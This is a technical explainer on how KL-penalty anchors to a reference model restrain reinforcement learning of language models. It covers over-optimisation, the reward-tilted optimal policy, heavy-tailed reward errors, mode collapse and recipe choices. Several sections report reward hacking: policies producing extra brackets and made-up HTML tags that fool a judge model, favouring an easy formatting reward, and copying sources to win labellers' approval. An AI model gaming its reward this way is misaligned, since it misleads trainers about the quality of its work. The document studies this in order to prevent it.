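# Anchoring reinforcement learning to a reference model when rewards are checkable or open-ended

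## Reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward, and the reference model that restrains it

An anchor is a penalty, bound or dataset that keeps a language model close to a reference model during reinforcement learning. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of that training. Trainers use anchors because the reward is usually an imperfect proxy for what they want, and a model trained on it for long enough tends to find bad responses that score well. But an anchor resists every change, including those the training is meant to produce.

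A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability that the model gives that response to a given prompt. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, which here means this distribution over responses. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has learned to predict large amounts of text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Imitation pulls the model toward one particular answer, token by token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds of response to avoid. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, but there must be a way to score the model's answers.

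### One training step

Training repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scored responses more likely. Methods differ in what they compare each score with. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, compares it with the prediction of a second trained network, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and compares each response's score with those of the others in a group sampled for the same prompt.

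Suppose the prompt is a word problem, the policy produces four responses, and a checker gives the correct ones, the first and last, a score of 1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives *advantages* of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the first and fourth responses more likely in their contexts and those of the second and third less likely. If the first response included an irrelevant calculation before reaching the right answer, the update reinforces that calculation too.

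With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal on that prompt. Groups are larger in practice. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses for each of about 144,000 questions.

### Where the score comes from

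Trainers want to raise the true reward, meaning the quality they care about. They cannot compute it, so they train on a proxy reward.

The most trustworthy proxy is a *verifiable reward*, a mechanical check that compares a final answer with the known one or runs a program against tests. It is still a proxy, because it does not assess the reasoning behind the answer, and a test suite covers only the cases that somebody wrote. The checker also has to find the answer in the text, so trainers often add a second reward for correct formatting. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model on school mathematics with both rewards and no restraint, and it favored the easy formatting reward over accuracy.

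For tasks with no such check, trainers can collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single number as a score. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, so if A scores one point higher, the person prefers A about 73% of the time. Reward models make errors, especially on responses unlike those in their training data. The human comparisons are also unreliable evidence of quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Chance agreement would be 25%.

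A *judge model*, an existing language model prompted to grade responses, is a cheaper source of scores. It can recognise a correct proof in an unfamiliar form, which a string comparison cannot. With a *rubric reward*, the judge checks the response against a list of criteria. Rubrics suit open-ended tasks such as advice or creative writing, which have many good responses. But a judge can misread a response, and a list of criteria leaves things out, so a response can satisfy every criterion and still be poor.

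Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward, or a higher score on the training problems, still means better performance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true reward to fall as the proxy rises. The standard example is answer length, as described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it gives them higher scores. At first the policy improves by producing longer answers. Then its answers reach lengths that the comparisons never covered, and the score keeps rising even though the extra words no longer help.

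Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without doing the task better. Ackermann and colleagues used a small judge model to grade answers to school mathematics problems, with the correct answers for comparison. Policies trained without an anchor learned to produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge mistakenly gave high marks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's actual accuracy on test problems fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it. With the usual anchor, accuracy rose to 55.5%.

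### The anchored objective

That usual anchor subtracts a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π samples for it, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The reference model is π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

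KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

The divergence is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The average is taken over the policy's own samples, so the penalty falls on responses that the policy now gives often and the reference would give rarely.

The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward a response loses for each nat of log-ratio between the policy and the reference. If β is zero, there is no anchor, and if it is very large, the policy hardly moves. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries and scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference's responses. If the policy comes to give some response twice as often as the reference does, the log-ratio is 0.69 nats and that response loses 0.07 points of reward. If the policy gives it 22,000 times as often,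 the log-ratio is 10 nats and the response loses 1 point. Because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change, a large enough error in the reward can still outweigh the penalty for a very large departure from the reference.

### Clipping limits a step, an anchor limits the journey

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy through *clipping*, which is easy to confuse with an anchor. Both methods divide each token's probability under the policy being updated by its probability under the slightly older policy that sampled the response. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, since the scores belong to responses from the older policy and become a worse guide as the new policy moves away from it.

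*DeepSeekMath*'s iterative algorithm, however, updates the older policy at every step and replaces the reference only at the start of each outer round of training. If a token starts with a probability of 0.10, a step to the upper edge of the band raises it to 0.12, the next raises it to 0.144, and ten such steps raise it to 0.62 without any step leaving the band. Comparison with a fixed reference captures the whole change, a log-ratio of 1.8 nats on that token alone.

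A recipe can therefore use either restraint without the other. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. It keeps the clip but widens its upper side so that improbable tokens can gain probability faster. DeepSeek's own run kept the penalty, but its clip had no effect because the run made only one update on each batch of responses, when the ratio was still 1. The restraints do interact, since Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each step also makes the distance from the starting model grow much more slowly. According to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, 2026 recipes for models that use tools over many turns have moved from penalties against a reference toward limiting drift from the sampling policy.

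### How the anchor came into use

KL control, a branch of optimal control theory, studies agents that maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to sequence models before large language models existed. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, then trained the network further on rules of music theory, with a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. They argued that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and that data alone was not enough either. The second stage reduced the share of notes that belonged to excessive repetitions from 63% to almost none, and listeners liked the new melodies better. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes had an average probability of 0.026 under the frozen copy, which is what random choice among the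 38 available notes would give.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty while training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human preferences. The penalty was meant to keep the output varied and the policy in the region where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. Labellers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time.

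The method worked less well for summaries. The policy trained on the most human data copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarising Reddit posts, and 98% when summarising news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copied sentences are at least accurate, and the authors suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The anchor was in place throughout, but it could not correct a flaw in the human judgements.

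Gao and colleagues then measured over-optimisation systematically. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores as the policies moved away from their starting point. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

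R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence in nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which means a later and higher peak.

In their test of the KL penalty, policies trained with and without it had the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty achieved no more than stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and it comes from one kind of reward model and one family of tasks. The brackets-and-tags experiment, where a KL penalty made the difference between 1.9% and 55.5%, suggests that the result does not hold everywhere, though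 that experiment did not compare the two policies at equal divergence.

Aouad and colleagues have since taken the amount of preference data into account. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more divergence adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The law closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons.

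### Distance is not harm

A limit on divergence in nats does not distinguish between harmless and harmful departures from the reference. If a policy learns to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference would use one time in a thousand, that adds 6.9 nats. If it also learns to answer "yes" to a question on which the reference was split evenly, and the right answer is "no", that adds only 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues make the general point that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

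Jaques and colleagues had already encountered an exploit that the reference model did little to prevent. In a second experiment, their network generated molecules as strings of characters and was rewarded for properties useful in a drug. It earned reward by repeating the single letter N or producing long chains of carbon, so they changed the reward to rule out both. The anchored network still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness, one of the rewarded properties, fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon was already common in the frozen reference model's output, so the penalty for departing from that model did little to discourage it.

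The opposite error appears in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues. The KL penalty that kept their 1.5-billion-parameter model from fooling the judge barely changed its accuracy when a mechanical check gave the reward (72.4% with the penalty, 72.9% without). For a model a third of the size, trained on the same problems with the same check, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% by holding back departures from the reference model that were mostly improvements.

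## What a KL penalty does to the best policy, with a worked example

In the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty stopped training from ruining one model but limited how much another improved. Both effects follow from a formula for the policy that maximises the anchored objective. Training would reach this policy with a perfect optimiser, unlimited time and a model that could represent any distribution over responses. No real run meets those conditions, and some of the disputes below are about how much that matters.

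### The formula

For a prompt x, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

To compute the best policy, we multiply the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β). We then divide by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

The proof is short. For a single prompt, the anchored objective is an average over the policy's samples, and taking out a factor of −β gives

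J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β ]

According to the formula, log π_ref + r/β is the same as log π* + log Z. Substituting this gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second lowers the objective unless π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

The last line also means that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, which is how Dymetman (2026) prefers to describe it in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same idea statistically, with the reference model as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) as the weight of the evidence for each response.

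Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

If two responses have the same proxy reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference for any β. The probabilities of a rare excellent answer and an equally rare exploit with the same score therefore rise by the same amount. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, derives the same ratio and uses it to show that if the reference gives two samples equal probability and the proxy scores the worse one higher, the best policy makes the worse one more likely.

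### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the reference model can give three answers to a prompt. The ordinary answer has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5. The better answer has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. The exploit has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The reference model gives the ordinary answer with probability 0.979. One of the other two answers has probability 0.020 and the other 0.001, and the true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty depends on which is more likely.

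| | Ordinary answer | Answer that began at 0.020 | Answer that began at 0.001 | Proxy reward | True reward if the exploit began at 0.020 | True reward if the better answer began at 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| β = 0.5 | 94.5% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.53 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| β = 0.1 | 23.9% | 72.5% | 3.6% | 0.88 | 0.156 | 0.844 |

When the exploit is more common than the better answer, weakening the anchor from β = 0.5 to β = 0.1 cuts the true reward to less than a third of its starting value. Keeping the anchor at 0.5 prevents nearly all of that loss, but it also prevents nearly all of the gain when the better answer is more common. The proxy reward and the divergence from the reference (0.02 nats at β = 0.5 and 2.4 nats at β = 0.1) are the same in both cases, so a trainer who watched only those two numbers could not tell the cases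 apart.

The change is also abrupt. The ordinary answer loses its majority when exp(0.5/β) reaches 0.979/0.021, or about 47, at β = 0.13. As β approaches zero, the ordinary answer disappears, and the true reward approaches 0.048 in the first case and 0.952 in the second. These limits depend only on the mix of good answers and exploits among the reference's top-scoring responses.

The formula also implies that as 1/β increases, the best policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the responses that policy currently gives. Weakening the anchor therefore helps while this covariance is positive. In the example, the covariance starts at about −0.005 in the first case and +0.005 in the second. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured would fit a covariance that is positive near the reference and becomes negative further from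 it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma and adds that near-optimal performance on the true reward requires either a strong reference model or a good proxy reward.

### The price of rarity

Suppose a prompt has a single correct answer, which the reference model gives one time in a million and which earns 1 point more than any other answer. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of that answer by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises it to only about 2% of responses. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier and raises the answer to 99.8% of responses.

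Two responses become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. Here that is 1/13.8, or 0.072. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this rule on a small artificial problem in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One group of responses had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer group had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The rule predicts that the rarer group becomes the more likely one when β falls below 0.132, and in the trained policy this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

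For rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman works out the β needed for a chosen success rate. To be right 90% of the time, the best policy needs a β of 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if the reference is right half the time. He argues from this that a fixed β has different effects on different starting models. The same arithmetic applies to different prompts within one run. With β at 0.1, the best policy solves a prompt 99.995% of the time if the reference solves it half the time. The anchor hardly matters on that prompt, but it decides the result on the one-in-a-million prompt. A policy that is always right must have a KL divergence from the reference of at least −log A nats, where A is the reference's success rate. That is 0.7 nats on the first prompt and 13.8 on the second.

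These figures assume that training finds the rare answer at all. With 64 samples per group, a one-in-a-million answer would appear in about one group in 16,000. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, blame the penalty for much of the failure of models trained on checkable rewards to discover new ways of solving problems, because it amplifies rare correct answers only in proportion to their reference probability. They also cite a theorem that, under ordinary sampling and updates, the trained policy can give a correct answer with noticeable frequency only if the reference already did. But the penalty cannot be the whole reason for that limit, since the best policy at β = 0.05 gives the one-in-a-million answer nearly every time. Sampling is the tighter constraint, and removing the penalty does not by itself ensure that the answer is sampled.

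### Errors with heavy tails

The rewards so far have had a maximum of 1. A reward model's score has no maximum, so its error can be large enough to make the KL penalty completely ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential function of t. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

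Their first theorem shows that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference stays arbitrarily small. Such a policy copies the reference almost all the time but occasionally gives a response with an extremely high proxy reward.

Suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses has an average score above 10, and its divergence from the reference is 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above a million in one response out of 100,000 also has an average above 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the reference's probability of scoring above t were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

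Such a policy differs from the reference in very few responses, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes while the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The sum Z(x) in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

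The theorem shows that these policies exist but does not show that training finds them. The authors think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing. The problem also cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as with a pass-or-fail check or a rubric score with a maximum. The authors warn against capping every reward, though, because a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

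They prove that if the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formula makes this plausible. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight on each output splits into exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, favouring large errors does not affect the true reward.

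Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. They also show that it is not enough for the errors to be light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of quality. Suppose the true reward follows a normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors of this kind only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. If the errors are large enough, the very highest proxy scores belong almost entirely to these middling answers, and selecting for still higher scores cannot raise quality more than one standard deviation above the average. The three-answer example breaks independence more crudely, because the only answer with an error is also the worst one. The true reward there falls to 0.156 even though the rewards are bounded.

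To see which theorem applies to real reward models, the paper examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on the chat model's text looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

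They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they inferred the tails of the errors from the scores rather than measuring the errors directly.

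The light tails are puzzling because Gao and colleagues did observe over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. This seems right to me only in a limited sense. It explains the damage without requiring the extreme scores that the search did not find, but nobody has measured that dependence here.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards to test their effect. They raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their sign, and used the results to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward. The transformation preserves the ranking of every pair of responses, yet under a KL penalty a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher score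 from the stronger model. The relationship was steadier with a divergence measure that penalizes large probability ratios more severely. The paper reports that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the experiment is a stress test. It shows that the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order, as the exponential in the formula implies.

### Does the objective itself destroy variety?

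Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, called *mode collapse*, nearly all of the probability goes to one answer or one kind of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem trainers have set, and they derive two causes of it from the odds formula.

First, small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely, if the two were equally likely under the reference model. Second, when correct answers earn equal rewards, as they usually do when a check marks answers right or wrong, the best policy keeps the reference's odds between them. A correct answer that was rare relative to another therefore stays rare relative to it,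 and lowering β does not help. They find related problems with forward KL, which averages over the reference's samples.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference could produce. That is true, but a response with probability 10^−43 will practically never be sampled, so it adds no useful variety. GX-Chen and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which all high-reward responses must have high probability. If the reference strongly favors some correct answers over others, a policy that exactly preserves those odds fails the standard even though it has lost no variety among correct answers. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*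 is more measured than the title, and says that common settings "tend to" concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

In their simplest experiment, the model collapsed more than their theory predicts. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, and the rest on 2. Because the rewards were equal, the best policy would have kept the starting model's odds between the two numbers, so something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

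Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a possible cause of mode collapse. When a policy follows the gradient of its average reward, the push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and the rest are wrong. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but the pushes are 0.18 and 0.06, so the more likely answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good. On a grid with four high-reward regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for spreading out.

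Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and say a KL penalty merely opposes it, which overstates the case when all correct answers earn the same reward. As wrong answers disappear, the advantages shrink toward zero and the drift slows. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back toward the reference model's. But at a β of 0.001 the pull is very weak, and a policy that has stopped producing 2s gets no samples from which to relearn them, which probably explains much of the result with the two numbers.

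To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by raising the reward of each high-scoring answer. The increase is β times the log of how many times rarer the answer is under the reference model than the most likely high-scoring answer, which exactly cancels the effect of its rarity. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. However, the remedy needs a trustworthy proxy. In the three-answer example, it makes the exploit and the better answer equally likely, so the true reward is 0.5 at every β, whichever one the reference favoured.

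### When the model cannot represent the target

With rewards of 1 and 0, as β approaches zero the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Of all the policies that are always right, this is the closest to the reference in KL divergence. Without a penalty, all of those policies are equally good, including one that always gives the same answer, but even a tiny penalty favours more varied answers.

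Dymetman worries that a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. A language model chooses one token at a time, so to avoid wrong answers it may have to choose early tokens based on their effects much later. Repeating one memorised answer is easier. When β is small, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs almost any loss of variety, so training favours concentrated policies the model can represent over varied ones it can only approximate. He presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

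He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are correct, and the reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. At β = 0.5, the trained policy spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% on 000, 111 and 222 combined, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

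The restriction on the policy explains only part of this. To always be right, such a policy must pair each middle token with a single outer token, so it can use at most three of the nine correct sequences. More variety lowers accuracy. The policy of this type that best covers the filtered model, as measured by forward KL, is right only 39% of the time. But the restriction does not explain the drop from three sequences to one. A policy that divides its answers among 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions can be just as accurate as one that always answers 000, and it is closer to the reference. It therefore scores higher on the objective at very small β, but gradient ascent did not find it.

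Dymetman found the same weakness when he removed the restriction. The policy could then represent the filtered model, but training that started from the reference model at a small β still collapsed. Starting instead from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

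## Deciding whether a checkable reward needs an anchor

Many recipes that train on verifiable rewards set β to zero, so nothing in the objective ties the policy to its starting model. The usual justification is that a correct check leaves little to exploit. In Lambert's *Post-Training Recipe Evolution and Advice*, a viewer makes this argument by saying that a reward model approximates human comparisons, which themselves only approximate what trainers care about, whereas a verifiable reward is the ground truth. Lambert replies "Overall yes" and adds that during work on Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, models learned mathematics from such rewards without getting worse at other things.

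If the check never passes a wrong answer, training doesn't need an anchor to prevent exploits. It raises the probability of right answers only, and an anchor can only hinder that.

Another argument against the anchor is that a penalty summed over tokens grows with length, and models trained on checkable rewards often learn to write long reasoning before they answer. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 nats per token, it sums to 1 nat over a 100-token response and 100 nats over a 10,000-token response. At a β of 0.01, the penalty on the long response is a full point, the entire reward for a correct answer under pass-or-fail scoring. According to Lambert, DAPO, an influential 2025 recipe, removed the penalty to make room for long reasoning chains.

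A policy trained without the penalty does not necessarily move arbitrarily far from the starting model. Lambert shows a run where a 7-billion-parameter model trained for about a million episodes with the penalty coefficient β set to zero. The reward climbed throughout, while the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated.

### Forgetting without an anchor

Trainers also use anchors to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how well a model keeps those abilities without an anchor. In separate runs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate example answers to the same prompts. They ran both methods with dozens of settings and tested the resulting models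 on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from imitation came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own samples, so each update reweights responses it already gives. Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in learning from wrong answers, so they tested the two differences separately on the science task. Models trained on their own samples forgot little, and models trained on outside text forgot more, whether or not the training used wrong answers.

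They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. That policy is the filtered model from the previous section, if the model being trained can represent it. The conditions are demanding, and real training can end at a different policy, as it did for the model that had to name 1 or 2 at random.

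*RL's Razor* is best known for the claim that forgetting tracks the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 96% of the variation (an R² of 0.96) in a small network that sorted images of handwritten digits into even and odd. Lambert quotes that figure, but for language models it was 0.71. The small network also allowed Shenfeld and colleagues to run a stronger test, in which they worked out the correct labels that required the least divergence and trained the network to imitate them. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, as it should if forgetting depends on divergence.

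*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link in language models. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both papers used forward KL, while the usual anchor penalises reverse KL. This difference probably matters little, because reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment (an R² of 0.93).

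This is good evidence that a short run on a checkable reward does not need an anchor to prevent forgetting. It has no bearing on exploits, because the theorem's policy is the one closest to the starting model among all policies that earn the reward. If the check passes some wrong answers, that policy keeps giving them.

### What developers have chosen

According to Lambert, three open recipes from 2025 (Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and Mistral's Magistral) set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero, while DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty against a reference model. For its V3.2 model, also from 2025, DeepSeek varied the strength of the penalty by domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. In 2026, GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention KL in its reinforcement learning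 objective.

Sources disagree about whether the earlier Kimi K2 used a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept one, while Lambert lists it among those without one. They may differ on what counts as a KL penalty, since a recipe can penalise departure from a recent copy of the policy without having a fixed reference.

Recipes for training agents show most clearly why some trainers now worry more about recent copies of the model. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on computer terminal tasks, with β at zero. Lambert, a co-author, reports that the team tried a small penalty, which made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Their main problem was drift from the policy that samples the responses. The sampling copy can be up to four updates old, and it runs on different software, which assigns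 slightly different probabilities to the same text. This mismatch matters more in long tasks. Lambert says that instability grew in tasks beyond ten turns and was absent in those below five.

*Tmax* therefore leaves a token out of the update if its probability under the two copies differs by more than 0.1. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 stays in even though its probability has tripled, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.65 is left out. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a KL penalty for a similar purpose. Its models trained from scratch and had no reference, so the penalty measured how far the policy had moved from the one that sampled the batch. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task.

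These restraints can stabilize training in place of an anchor, but they can't replace its protection against exploits because, like clipping, they measure change from a policy that moves during training.

Other developers have kept the reference model. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps with a KL penalty, replacing the reference from time to time. It argues that dropping the penalty suits models trained only on text prediction, while models that already reason coherently benefit from keeping it. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse with a trillion-parameter model. It kept the penalty while teaching a model trained only on text prediction to reason, although this was the stage at which the model had to change most. It then fine-tuned the original model on shortened versions of the resulting solutions and continued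 reinforcement learning without the penalty, arguing that a penalty "would unnecessarily restrict further exploration" from such a strong starting point.

Both recipes worked, so the quality of the starting model does not seem to determine whether a checkable reward needs an anchor. Successful recipes are weak evidence about any one component, because they differ in so many others.

### The same problems with a check and with a judge

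Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on school mathematics. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on the GSM8K problem set, varying the use of a KL penalty and whether the correctness reward came from a mechanical check or a judge model. The policy gave eight responses to each problem. With the mechanical check, a correct answer earned up to 2 points. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, graded each response from 1 to 5, and the experimenters rescaled its grade to a maximum of 2. Under both rewards, a response could earn another 3 points for its format. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

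| Source of the correctness reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Mechanical check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

At both sizes, the model did better without the penalty when a check gave the reward and better with it when a judge did. However, the two large differences come from different models. With the penalty, the smaller model scored 7.9 points lower under the check, and the larger one scored 53.6 points higher under the judge. The smaller model's 3.5-point gain under the judge is within the variation between its three runs, and the larger model's half-point difference under the check comes from only one run with the penalty and one without.

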